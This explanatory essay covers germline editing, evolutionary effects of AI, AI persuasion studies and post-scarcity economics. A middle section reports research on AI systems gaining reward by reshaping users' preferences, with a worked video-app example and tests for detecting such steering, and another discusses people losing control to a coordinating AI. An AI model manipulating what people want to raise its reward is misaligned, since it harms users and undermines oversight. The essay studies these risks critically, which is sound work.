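Seventy countries ban human germline editing as too dangerous, according to Hunt's *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (2026). NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that using edited embryos to make babies is illegal in the United States, and that Congress has long barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering such experiments. Many countries do allow research on donated embryos, usually for up to 14 days. The law on choosing embryos is looser. Britain allows screening only for serious diseases, but some countries have no specific rules, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic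 screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies*.

Companies want to change the law on editing. Origin Genomics, in New York, tests gene-editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos and hopes to use its safety data to persuade Congress to lift the ban. Preventive, in San Francisco, does similar work. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* also names Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics, which closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics and now runs Origin, says she is interested only in healthy children. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, told NPR that such companies are really in the business of "baby improvement".

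The first known gene-edited babies were born in 2018, after the Chinese scientist He Jiankui tried to make embryos resistant to HIV. He went to prison for it. Doctors have since used base editing to treat children with leukaemia and a baby with a rare metabolic disease, but the patients' future children won't inherit those changes.

### What a superintelligence could and couldn't speed up

Finding causal variants would be an obvious job for a superintelligence, but it would still have to run experiments. Neighbouring variants on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so a variant linked to a disease may be a harmless neighbour of the one that causes it. If two variants always occur together in a set of health records, no analysis of those records can tell which one causes the disease. A laboratory has to change one at a time in living cells and observe the effect. A superintelligence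 could choose the most informative experiments and run many of them at once.

A superintelligence could also design better editing tools. The preprint's results suggest improvements such as cleaner guides and editing within about 5 to 12 hours of fertilisation, before the embryo copies its DNA. Origin is already testing editors designed with the help of AI, though on other kinds of cells. If Visscher and colleagues are right that the technology is about 30 years away, a superintelligence might save the most time by improving these tools.

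Predicting side effects would be harder. Visscher and colleagues estimate that only one person in two billion carries all ten protective variants against Alzheimer's disease, so there aren't a thousand such people to study. A superintelligence would have to work out from cell biology what the combination does, and then find a way to check.

Some edits could be checked quickly. Doctors can measure a child's cholesterol, for example, within a few years of birth. But Alzheimer's disease mostly affects old people, so direct evidence that an edit prevents it would take 70 years or more. Animal tests can catch some dangers sooner, and Visscher and colleagues want them done first, particularly in other primates. They would then edit for single-gene diseases that kill young children, move on to severe childhood diseases and adult ones, and only later edit a few variants for something like Alzheimer's.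 If each stage had to wait for results from the one before, most of the time would be spent waiting for children to grow up.

Even with perfect tools, the population would change slowly. If people lived to 80, births stayed steady and every baby born from tomorrow carried an edit, about a third of the population would have it after 27 years, and everyone would after 80. If only 1 per cent of babies carried it, about 1 person in 300 would have it after 27 years.

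Laboratory breeding might shorten a generation from decades to perhaps months. If technicians could grow eggs and sperm from an embryo's stem cells, they could combine them into new embryos, pick the best and repeat. Nobody has produced a child this way. The method would allow far larger changes in a single birth, but the child would still need decades to grow up, and the larger the change, the less anyone could learn about its effects from people already alive.

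A superintelligence also could not obtain consent from an embryo or the embryo's descendants. Laurie Zoloth, a professor of religion and ethics at the University of Chicago, told Hunt that nobody can run a trial of a pregnancy without an actual pregnancy and a child. Parents also consent to ordinary medicine for their children, but usually to treat a child who is already ill. Editing the body cells of adults avoids much of the difficulty because patients can decide for themselves. Visscher and colleagues accept that it may be the better option if it becomes cheap and safe, although each generation would need it again. Because the edits are not inherited, a planner could not use them to change heredity.

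### Side effects, lost diversity and eugenics

Many variants affect several traits at once, which biologists call pleiotropy. One example is CCR5, the gene He Jiankui targeted. *Human enhancement* (Almeida and Diogo, 2019) reports that losing the gene's function protects against HIV but seems to raise the risk of severe reactions to influenza. Among people with multiple sclerosis, those with the mutation are twice as likely to die early. The mutation may also improve memory, although the evidence comes from mice. Embryo selection has the same problem, since the variants linked to high IQ are also somewhat linked to anorexia, according to AFHU, a fundraising organization for the Hebrew University.

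One safeguard is to use only combinations of variants that some living people already carry. This is sensible for medicine and would still allow large reductions in disease, but it rules out most of the changes an ambitious planner would want. Visscher and colleagues themselves warn that a very large change in a trait may reduce survival or fertility if natural selection has been keeping that trait near its average.

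People also worry that editing would make humanity too uniform. Modern crops are productive but vulnerable to epidemics, partly because they are so alike, and Almeida and Diogo cite evidence that domestication reduces genetic diversity. Visscher and colleagues reply that common traits depend on tens of thousands of places in the genome, so changing ten of them leaves almost all the variation in place. They add that people now fight epidemics mainly with medicine and public health, not with genetic variety. This is convincing for ten edits, but less so for a programme that pushed everyone towards the same target for centuries, since it would keep using up variation in whatever it selected for.

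The history of eugenics is the most serious objection. The movement began in Victorian Britain, where its supporters wanted people like themselves to have more children. Governments in the United States, Canada, Germany and elsewhere later restricted who could have children, some by forced sterilisation, and the Nazis committed mass murder in its name. Visscher and colleagues argue that editing need not repeat this if it follows modern clinical genetics, in which counsellors give patients information and leave the choice to them. Biopolitical Times' *Briefly Noted* objects that they define eugenics too narrowly, as state interference with personal freedom. It notes that their co-author Julian Savulescu wrote in an earlier paper that "eugenic selection of embryos is now possible" and argued that couples should select the child they expect to have the best life.

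Even without state coercion, people's free choices can lead to a result most of them would dislike. Visscher and colleagues calculate that inequality in disease risk rises when a small share of the population has edited genomes, and falls below its starting level only once more than half do. They also expect that countries might feel pressure to allow the editing of traits such as intelligence for fear of falling behind those that already do. In a survey they cite, 64 per cent of respondents in India favoured using germline editing to raise intelligence, far more than in any other country surveyed.

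Leaving the choice to parents is a good answer to the charge of coercion, but it makes steering much harder. Parents who choose freely will want different things, and many will not want editing at all, so the population may change without moving toward any particular target. A government that wanted a particular average by a particular date would need most parents to make the same choice. It could offer payments, as in the first example, and accept that the change would take centuries. To get results faster, it would have to recruit more people, and it would be more tempted to coerce them.

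## How AI could change people without a genetic programme

Anyone who sets out to change human heredity has to wait for children to be born and grow up. AI that people use every day could change them without a genetic programme, by affecting who has children or what people want. Changes in who has children still take generations to alter the population's genes, but one conversation can change an opinion in 15 minutes.

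### Everyday AI and natural selection

The evolutionary biologist Brooks (2024) thinks AI could select among people unintentionally, as people did when wolves began to turn into dogs. *Smaller brains?* describes how grey wolves started to hang around humans about 30,000 years ago. People killed or chased away the more skittish and aggressive ones, so the calmer wolves left more offspring.

Brooks compares AI to other species that people live with. Some are mutualists, meaning each side gives the other something it needs. AI could remember things for people, as writing already does. He says human brains have shrunk over recent millennia as shared knowledge took over some of the work of memory, and AI might let them shrink further. This would make births safer, and people could still do remarkable things as long as they had access to the AI. But a mutualist can evolve into a parasite. Social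 media platforms began as a useful way to keep in touch, and Brooks thinks many users now lose time to them that they need for sleep and company. If this affected who survived and had children, selection might favour people who can ignore posts designed to enrage them. AI friends and partners might similarly lead to descendants who feel less lonely on their own.

Brooks admits that all this is speculative and may well be wrong. He thinks AI companions are probably already affecting who finds a mate, but he expects AI to have a small effect on gene frequencies compared with its effects on culture and people's lives. His review appeared in *The Quarterly Review of Biology*, and Neuroscience News reprints the abstract in *How AI Could Shape Human Evolution in Subtle Yet Profound Ways*.

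If AI companions cut everyone's number of children by a tenth, the population would shrink but the mix of genetic variants would stay the same. If the more sociable half of the population instead had 2 per cent more children than the other half, the mix would change, but slowly. With a heritability of 0.5, the breeder's equation gives a rise in sociability of about 0.004 standard deviations a generation, so a rise of one standard deviation would take about 250 generations.

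*Pan-Evo*, a paper on the evolution of information, suggests that selection for smaller brains could take thousands of generations to have much effect, because the variants responsible are usually rare and recessive and so affect only people with two copies. If 1 per cent of the copies of a gene in a population are the rare variant, about one person in 10,000 has two. Selection could act sooner on the many common variants that also affect brain size.

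### Could selection act on people and AI together?

Paul Rainey, of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, argues more radically in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) that a person and an AI device could become a single unit of selection. Natural selection acts on things that vary, reproduce and resemble their parents, if some of the variation affects how well they reproduce. Several times in life's history, separate units have merged into a larger one that meets these conditions as a whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells gave rise to animals and plants, and two microbes merged into the kind of complex cell that animals and plants are made of.

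It is hard to explain how groups could start to reproduce as groups, because reproduction is complicated and selection on groups can't have shaped it before groups reproduced. Rainey's answer is ecological scaffolding, in which the surroundings at first cause groups to reproduce. He imagines pond bacteria that need oxygen from the surface and can stay there only by clinging to reeds. One cell settles on each reed and grows into a mat. When a mat gets too heavy it sinks, and a cell from another mat drifts over and starts a new one in its place. The mats now vary, reproduce and resemble their parents, although no cell has evolved any ability to form a group. Mats that last longer have more chances to spread, so selection starts to favour cells that build durable mats, even if those cells grow more slowly.

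Rainey also reports an experiment with two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that differ only in whether they glow red or green. The experimenters put equal mixtures, which look yellow, into 60 wells. Every 48 hours they discarded 30 of the 60 communities and used about 100 cells from each survivor to start each of two new ones. They kept the communities closest to yellow in one version and chose the survivors at random in the control. After 35 cycles, the faster-growing green cells had taken over the control communities, but the communities selected for colour were still mixed.

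This shows that selection on whole communities can overcome selection among the cells inside them, but the experimenters had to keep imposing it. A sample of 100 cells from an even mixture is typically off by about five cells, and at the start the bacteria had no way of correcting such errors. Rainey expects that continued selection would favour cells that interact in ways that restore the balance. In theoretical models, such communities keep resembling their parents after the outside selection stops. The experiment didn't test this because selection continued throughout the 35 cycles.

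For people, the scaffold would be a law requiring everyone to have an AI device and parents to copy what their devices had learned onto their children's. Each pair of person and device would then have offspring pairs that resembled it. Rainey thinks families already do a little of this when they hand down phones with the parents' apps on them. He answers the objection that hammers also affect people's lives by saying that a hammer can hardly learn from its user and respond. But he thinks humans are extremely unlikely to evolve into colonies like those of bees, with most people giving up reproduction, and he calls that prospect "truly horrific".

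The weakest part of the proposal is the resemblance between parent and child devices, because companies can update their AI systems for every family at once. If updates replaced 10 per cent of a device's inherited contents each year, less than 6 per cent would be left after 27 years, when the child might have children too. Most of the differences between families would disappear, leaving selection little variation to act on. The process would also be slow, since 35 human generations take more than 900 years, whereas the bacteria completed 35 cycles in 70 days.

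### Three routes, and only two new individuals

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) describes three routes by which AI might become part of human evolution. "Autogenic" refers to a new component that a lineage produces from within, as humans have produced AI.

On the first route, an AI system lasts for a long time and improves as its developers retrain it, but it has no offspring. Rainey thinks today's large language models broadly fit this description. Such a system could change which people have the most children, for example by influencing how they communicate and make decisions. This would alter selection on humans without creating a new individual, because no combination of person and AI would produce more combinations like itself. The closest case would be a society that allowed people to have children only if they used a particular AI system, but even there only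 the people would be reproducing.

The second route begins with AI systems that copy themselves, vary and evolve as separate lineages. They might then form partnerships with humans, as symbiotic species do with each other, and both sides would need ways to deal with partners that cheated. In April 2026 a group of researchers including the biologist Eörs Szathmáry warned that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge and bring special risks, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

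In the third route, children inherit AI from their parents, as under the law described above. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for a new individual because the pair of person and AI would itself reproduce. He adds that businesses might go through something similar. Firms compete, but they don't normally have offspring. If an AI system held a firm's routines, training and ways of making decisions, someone could copy it to a new site and recruit new people, and the new firm would resemble the old one. Competition would favour the firms best at copying themselves, and those firms would tend to keep staff who followed the system's instructions. This seems more plausible than the family version, because a firm could copy itself many times within one human generation. But it would change who has which job, and would affect human genes only if those jobs affected how many children people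 had.

The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) explains that Rainey's paper sets out the conditions under which biologists could recognise such a transition, but does not predict that one will happen.

### Would humans end up like mitochondria?

In a 2025 opinion piece, Rainey and Michael Hochberg of the University of Montpellier ask readers to imagine an AI that is spread across the world and doesn't reproduce, but works as a unified whole (opening reprinted in Bownds, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, 2025). According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they see early signs of integration between humans and AI in AI's influence on partner choice, careers and access to education, and in people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions. In the long run,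 humans might supply energy and reproduction while AI handled information.

Their model is the merger of two microbes that produced the complex cell. One became the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondria, which supply energy and have lost most of their genes. Rainey concludes that the partner that starts a merger may not end up in control. Having made AI would not protect humans from ending up in the position of the mitochondria. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) likewise describes humans as possible parts of an entity that AI coordinates.

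Hochberg says in the Max Planck release that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy and still led to more complex and stable organisation. But the stability of the whole is no comfort to a person who expects to become one of its parts.

The comparison has serious limits. Both microbes reproduced independently before they merged, but today's AI systems don't. Mitochondria can't live outside the cell, whereas people still have all their genes and could survive without AI, even if much less well. Mitochondria also reach the next generation only through the cell's offspring, so both benefit when the cell reproduces. A company that sells an AI system has no such tie to its users' children.

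The comparison with biology does hold in one respect, since control can pass to whichever part coordinates the others, regardless of which came first. That possibility is what makes the comparison alarming, but people could lose control to AI just by relying on it for more and more decisions, even if nobody's genes changed and no new individual evolved. If a new evolutionary individual did emerge, it wouldn't necessarily have a mind of its own. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, distinguishes evolutionary from cognitive individuals and asks what further organisation a combination of human and AI would need to count as a cognitive one.

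### How an AI system can gain by changing what people want

Preferences can change much faster than genes. Engineers often describe an AI system's choices as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of possible states, possible actions, the probability of each change of state after an action, and a reward function that scores each step. Because the reward function is fixed, an MDP is a poor fit for a system that serves people, who change their minds.

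Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace the single reward function with a family of them, written R_θ, where θ stands for whatever currently determines how a person judges things, such as their tastes. The system's actions can change θ, so a person may give the same event a high score today and a low one next year. They show that existing methods for aligning AI with human preferences may then systematically reward questionable kinds of influence.

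For example, suppose a video app tries to maximise the sum of a viewer's daily ratings over 100 days. At first she rates woodworking lessons 6 out of 10 and filmed quarrels 2. But ten days of quarrels would change her tastes, and she would then rate quarrels 9 and lessons 3. Showing only lessons would give the app 600 points, while showing only quarrels would give it 830 (2 a day for ten days, then 9 a day for 90).

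| What the app shows | Total of her ratings on the day | Total by her original tastes | Total by her later tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons for 100 days | 600 | 600 | 300 |
| Quarrels for 100 days | 830 | 200 | 900 |

The app could change her without wanting to. With these numbers, a program that tried many schedules and kept the one with the highest total rating would end up with quarrels only if it planned at least 24 days ahead. Over a shorter period, the later ratings wouldn't make up for the low ratings of the first ten days.

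Scoring the app by the viewer's original tastes would remove the incentive to change them, but the same rule would count against a music teacher whose pupil slowly comes to love Bach. Scoring by the viewer's later tastes would count almost any change as good if people were happy with it afterwards. A better rule would have to consider how the change came about and whether the viewer would have agreed to it beforehand, and neither is easy to turn into a number. The formal argument is only about incentives and doesn't show that any particular app has learned to exploit them.

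Something similar might happen to whole cultures. Yong, Groome and Tan (2026), in *The sterile society*, argue that competition makes people chase measurable stand-ins, such as clicks, for things that are hard to measure, such as a good film. Recommendation systems and chatbots speed this up because whatever does well in one round becomes material for the next. Yong and colleagues expect entertainment, news and advice to become more and more alike, although nobody wants that result. One of their examples is dating apps, which let people compare many possible partners on a few visible traits, such as looks and wealth, whereas people who meet at work or in a religious community see one another in many situations. If they are right, software that sorts profiles may also affect who has children with whom, as Brooks suspects of AI companions. But they argue from theory and examples and don't measure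 how much variety AI has removed. Some of their examples, such as football teams that rely on set pieces, don't depend on AI.

### AI that sets out to persuade

The evidence is much better for persuasion, where someone chooses which opinion the AI promotes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, and the researchers measured each persuader's effect against that group.

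Ordinary online workers shifted opinions by 4.7 points, and workers who had done best in an earlier persuasion tournament shifted them by 7.2. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, managed 8.3 points. They had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI shifted opinions by about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

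Forty-three of the debaters came back for a second experiment after about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They reached 9.7 points, an improvement that could be due to chance, and were still 4.1 points behind the AI. The AI had averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly. When the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, with roughly 51 words per message and a wait of 92 seconds, its lead disappeared.

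Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage came from delivering more information faster. If they are right, a superintelligence may be only somewhat more persuasive than current AI, because people can read only so much. But current AI can already persuade people effectively. The study used commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and in its last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

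Chatbots may be less persuasive in real campaigns than in experiments, because participants have agreed to hold a conversation and voters at home can leave the chat. Rival campaigns can also use the same models, so their efforts may partly cancel out. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and a company that runs a popular chatbot has access to its users that no rival campaign can match.

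The 13-point change was measured right after the conversation. For anyone with a long-run aim, how quickly the change fades matters just as much. Suppose half of any shift disappears each month. A single conversation that moves someone by 10 points then has almost no effect after seven months. But if the chatbot has such a conversation with the same person every month, and the shifts add up, that person's opinion eventually stays 10 to 20 points from where it began. Regular contact can therefore make up for the fading, as long as people keep coming back and the same arguments keep working.

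### When influence becomes steering

The people who chased off nervous wolves were not steering, because they had no plan to make dogs and so no target to correct towards. The same is true of the effects Brooks expects from everyday AI. Rainey's long-lasting AI without offspring would steer human evolution only if someone gave it a target for human traits or it acquired one. The experimenters with the red and green bacteria did steer, because they wanted yellow communities, checked the colours every two days and discarded the communities that had drifted furthest from yellow. A government could steer in a similar way with inherited AI devices by deciding what they taught children and continually adjusting the lessons. Rainey worries that political or religious groups would interfere in this way.

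A single persuasive conversation is too short to count as steering, but a campaign would be steering people if it polled the same group every month and sent its chatbot back to those who had changed their minds.

The video app is a harder case because it aims at high ratings, and changing the viewer's tastes is only a means to that. To test whether it steers tastes, researchers could run it with simulated viewers, move their tastes back towards woodworking and see what it does. If it starts another run of quarrels, even though it loses points at first, and stops once the new taste has returned, it is correcting for drift. An app that showed quarrels merely because they were cheap to make would carry on as before. Researchers could also remove the benefit of changing tastes by making the app plan only 20 days ahead. With the numbers above, it should then stick to lessons. If it still showed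 quarrels, it would not be doing so to win higher ratings later.

These tests show what the app responds to, but not what its makers intended. To learn that, an investigator would need the company's records of what it told the system to maximise, which changes in viewers it measured and what managers did with the results. Suppose an internal study showed that the app was giving viewers a taste for quarrels. Managers who read it and did nothing would be knowingly allowing the change. If they set a target for how many viewers should acquire the taste, and adjusted the app whenever the number fell short, they would be steering viewers.

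## How far a superintelligence could end scarcity

An AI system could narrow the gap between what people want and what they have by changing their wants or by producing more of what they already want. Most people who predict post-scarcity expect wants to stay much as they are while AI produces so much, so cheaply, that nearly everyone can satisfy them. Machines would take over research, then manual work, and then the building of more machines. Many economists accept that this could begin, but they doubt how far it would go once making cheap goods requires inputs that are still expensive.

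### A country of geniuses and its limits

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes an early version of the argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks at a time, and operates robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and expects it to achieve in 5 to 10 years the progress in biology that would otherwise take 50 to 100.

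He does not expect 100 years of progress in one year. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by training more pilots, and he thinks intelligence can run short of partners in the same way. He therefore asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. The online simulator *Marginal Returns to Intelligence* lists his five limiting factors:

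- Experiments take real time.
- Some problems need data that nobody has yet collected.
- Some systems are intrinsically complex.
- People may resist a change, or may have to stay involved in it.
- Physical laws set hard limits.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around most of these limits over time, but not around physical laws. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), agrees with much of Amodei's essay but thinks human failings and existing laws and institutions will slow progress more than Amodei expects.

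Other critics, in the LessWrong comments under *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, thought the essay forecast too little change. One saw no reason why AI should stop at roughly the level of the best humans. If AI beat top experts in 2027 and humanity then went as fast as possible, this commenter expected energy production to grow more than ten-billion-fold by 2035. That would take about 33 doublings in eight years, or one every three months, and the commenter doesn't explain how they reached the figure. Another commenter pointed to a footnote in which Amodei says the pace he forecasts is probably close to what society can absorb without extreme turbulence, so his forecast may partly reflect what people would tolerate.

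### From research to factories

Amodei mentions robotics, manufacturing and energy only in passing. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give them much more room. They begin by asking how much extra research effort it would take to fit a century of technological progress into a decade, and they use a standard formula from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

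S is total research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. λ is set at 0.75 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, and β is set at 2.4 because the easiest ideas are found first. In the long run, technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort, so if effort grows at 4 per cent a year, technology grows at 1.25 per cent a year.

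To make progress ten times as fast immediately, research effort has to increase about 21.5-fold, since 21.5 to the power 0.75 is 10. It then has to grow by 40 per cent a year to maintain that pace as ideas get harder to find, which brings the total increase over ten years to about 620-fold. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

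Research also needs laboratories. If physical inputs carry a weight of 0.3 and don't grow at all, the same calculation requires about 7,400 times as much thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for 10,000 times, which is still far below the ten-million-fold increase. But in this formula, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. In a footnote prompted by the economist Phil Trammell, they try a version in which extra researchers gradually run out of useful things to do while they wait for experiments. The ten-million-fold increase then speeds progress up only about 13 times, and they accept that the case is no longer clear once ideas also get harder to find.

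Even if a century of technological progress happened in a decade, it wouldn't bring post-scarcity by itself. Over the last hundred years, technology raised average incomes by about 1 per cent a year, enough to multiply them by about 2.7. Most of the abundance in a post-scarcity world would have to come from machines that build machines.

Until now, a factory owner who bought more machines also needed more people to run them, so labour limited how fast industry could grow. If robots could replace almost all of those people, factories could build more factories with few workers. Suppose automated factories could double their number in two years if they all built factories, but only three-quarters do so while the rest make other goods. The number of factories then grows by 75 per cent every two years, which means it doubles about every two and a half years and grows about 16-fold in ten.

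MacAskill and Moorhouse also estimate how quickly a robot could pay for itself. In their example, a good humanoid robot costs about $100,000 and replaces a worker who earns $50,000 a year. The robot works almost around the clock, about five times as many hours as the worker, so its work is worth $250,000 a year. After $25,000 in annual running costs, it earns back its price in less than six months.

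This calculation values the robot's work at today's human wage, but large numbers of robots would push that wage down. Their work would become cheaper and more abundant for buyers, but less profitable for investors. At a tenth of today's wage, the robot would earn only its running costs, and investors would stop buying more unless those costs fell too. Mass production would help by making robots cheaper. The price of solar panels fell by about 20 per cent each time cumulative production doubled. If robot prices fell at the same rate, a 100,000-fold increase in cumulative production would bring a 100,000-dollar robot down to about 2,500 dollars.

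Energy would eventually limit growth on Earth, but the limit is far above current use. Humans use energy at about 0.01 per cent of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the planet, so energy use could double about 13 times before matching that rate. With a doubling every two and a half years, that would take 33 years. Materials might run short sooner. Using solar panels to increase energy use a hundredfold would require about 20 billion tonnes of copper, roughly three times all known and estimated deposits, although MacAskill and Moorhouse expect better mining or substitutes to make up the shortfall. Fusion would avoid the need for panels but would add heat. If fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth, the planet would warm by about 25 degrees Celsius. Growth beyond that point would have to happen in space.

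### When some tasks stay expensive

Imagine a household that always buys the same bundle of goods and services for 100 dollars. AI makes the tasks behind 80 dollars of that cost free, and nothing else changes. The bundle now costs 20 dollars, so the household can buy five of them. If the free tasks made up 95 per cent of the cost, it could buy 20 bundles, and at 99 per cent it could buy 100. With s as the share of the cost that becomes free:

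maximum increase = 1 / (1 − s)

A much smarter machine adds little here unless it can do more of the tasks. If the 80 dollars' worth of tasks become ten times cheaper, the household can buy 3.6 bundles. If they become a hundred times cheaper, it can buy 4.8. Automating tasks that make up another tenth of the original cost raises the limit on what the household can buy from 5 bundles to 10.

The formula also gives an upper limit, because it assumes that workers and other resources can move from the free tasks to the expensive ones. If the remaining 20 per cent is surgery and none of the redundant office workers can become surgeons, surgeons do as many operations as before and the number of complete bundles doesn't rise.

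On the other hand, real households don't buy fixed bundles. When recordings became cheap, people listened to more of them and perhaps went to fewer concerts. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, e, which is the percentage rise in the quantity of one thing relative to another when its relative price falls by 1 per cent. A fixed bundle has an elasticity of zero. At an elasticity of one, people keep spending the same share of their money on each thing whatever happens to prices. Between zero and one, the ceiling becomes:

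maximum increase = [1 / (1 − s)]^(1 / (1 − e))

| Share of cost that becomes free | Fixed bundle (e = 0) | Some substitution (e = 0.5) | Constant spending shares (e = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 times | 25 times | no ceiling |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times | no ceiling |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | no ceiling |

A modest change in how readily people substitute cheap goods for expensive ones therefore matters as much as automating many more tasks. If the elasticity of substitution is one or more, output as economists measure it can grow without limit.

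### What the growth models disagree about

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built one of the standard models of AI and growth, in which machines take over tasks in producing both goods and ideas. According to the summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), AI could in principle make growth speed up without limit, known as a growth singularity, but the sectors that are hard to improve hold it back. A 2026 model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti also has an elasticity below one, and slowly improving human labour drags on growth. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), output has a ceiling when the elasticity is below one, however many machines the economy adds.

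Pascual Restrepo reaches a different result by changing one assumption. In his 2025 model, a machine with enough computing power can do any human task. Machines eventually do all the work that is essential to growth, meaning work whose value would rise without limit if its supply stayed fixed. The economy then grows along with its computing power. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

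*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) questions whether every task is equally easy to automate. Moravec's paradox is the observation that what people find effortless, such as walking through a cluttered room or picking up a cup, often takes a machine far more computation than mathematics does. If essential physical tasks need enough computing power, people may go on doing them for a very long time, or forever if the world's computing power has a limit. Growth theory can't settle this disagreement, which is largely about how much computing power robots need to learn to use their hands. A superintelligence might find ways to control a robot with less computation, so the needs of today's robots are a weak guide to those of future ones.

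*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that human oversight would remain a bottleneck even with good robots, because somebody has to check that machines have done what people wanted. Even if machines do 99 per cent of the work, the 1 per cent left for human oversight prevents a singularity, or infinite growth. By the arithmetic above, though, output could still rise a hundredfold with a fixed bundle, which is more than most people would call abundance.

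Bottlenecks can also shrink. *Bridging Distant Ideas* mentions another 2026 model in which a singularity is still possible despite them if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. One possible reason is that, with the fixed bundle, the ceiling on output doubles every year if the share of tasks that machines can't do halves every year.

The path to ending scarcity starts with AI research, which has bottlenecks of its own. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress. Better capability lets an AI researcher do more kinds of work, while better efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Capability alone raises the limit on what research can achieve but doesn't add researchers, so in this model both must keep improving for growth to continue. If doubling all past research effort less than doubles either one, each round of progress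 adds less research effort than the next round needs, and growth slows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, computing power for experiments and data as inputs that could run short. For example, adding AI researchers may help little if they can't judge which projects are worth doing and must wait for a few humans to choose.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys work of this kind and concludes that predictions of output after AGI (AI that matches people at most cognitive work) are "radically assumption-sensitive". In the table, for example, raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 1 removes the 25-fold ceiling, and nobody has observed how people substitute between goods when most of them cost almost nothing.

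### Cheap goods can make land dearer

Musk and others often argue as if things stop being scarce once they cost almost nothing to make. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, argues that the total amount people spend on those things matters more than their price. His model economy has an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a general resource that people can consume directly or use to make the automated good. When everyone values land and the general resource in the same proportion, the total rent on land is:

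total rent = (β/γ) × (M − qX)

M is the total amount of the general resource, which is also the unit for all prices. People buy a quantity X of the automated good at price q, so they spend qX on it. The weights β and γ show how much people value land and the general resource.

When AI makes automated goods cheaper, the rent on land can rise or fall, depending on how much more of those goods people buy. Suppose the two weights are equal, M is 100, and people spend 60 on automated goods, which leaves 40 for rent. AI then cuts the price of automated goods to a tenth. If people buy twice as many, they spend only 12 on them and rent rises to 88. If they buy 15 times as many, they spend 90 and rent falls to 10.

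The outcome depends on how quickly people's desire for automated goods fades as they get more of them. If it fades fast, they buy only a little more and use the resources they save to compete for land, whose supply is fixed. If it fades slowly, the automated sector absorbs more resources than before. Song simulated three rates, and the price of the fixed good fell by 3.7 units at the slowest, stayed the same at the middle one and rose by 7.1 at the fastest. The satiation that would make weak post-scarcity possible would also drive up rents.

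Song calls a sector abundant only if total spending on it shrinks towards zero as its productivity rises. This test measures how much of the economy's resources the sector uses, so a sector can fail it even when everyone has plenty of what the sector makes. In the second case above, people have 15 times as many goods as before, and most would probably call that abundance.

The rent on computer chips could also either disappear or last. If better software lets a fixed stock of chips do increasingly more while demand stays the same, the rent falls to almost nothing, as it did in one simulation where it started at 64 units. If the chips instead cap total output and people still want more than that, the rent lasts. In another simulation, it rose from 446 to 607. A chip shortage today therefore doesn't show that chips would stay valuable in a post-scarcity economy.

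All these results are theoretical. Song's numbers come from simulations of invented economies and don't forecast any real one. The model also assumes competition, but a monopolist could keep the price of automated goods high no matter how little they cost to make. Song used AI tools extensively for the derivations and says the proofs still need a final human check, but the main formula is easy to check because it follows from adding up what people spend. Researchers could test its predictions about rent with data on cities where automation advanced at different speeds. Ownership would determine who receives the rents.

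### What no factory can make

Machines can make some land more useful. Taller buildings fit more homes on a plot, and faster trains put more plots within reach of a city centre, though nobody can add more land beside the same park. By contrast, people could use far more energy than they do now, but as long as the supply is finite, a data centre and a desalination plant may still compete for it.

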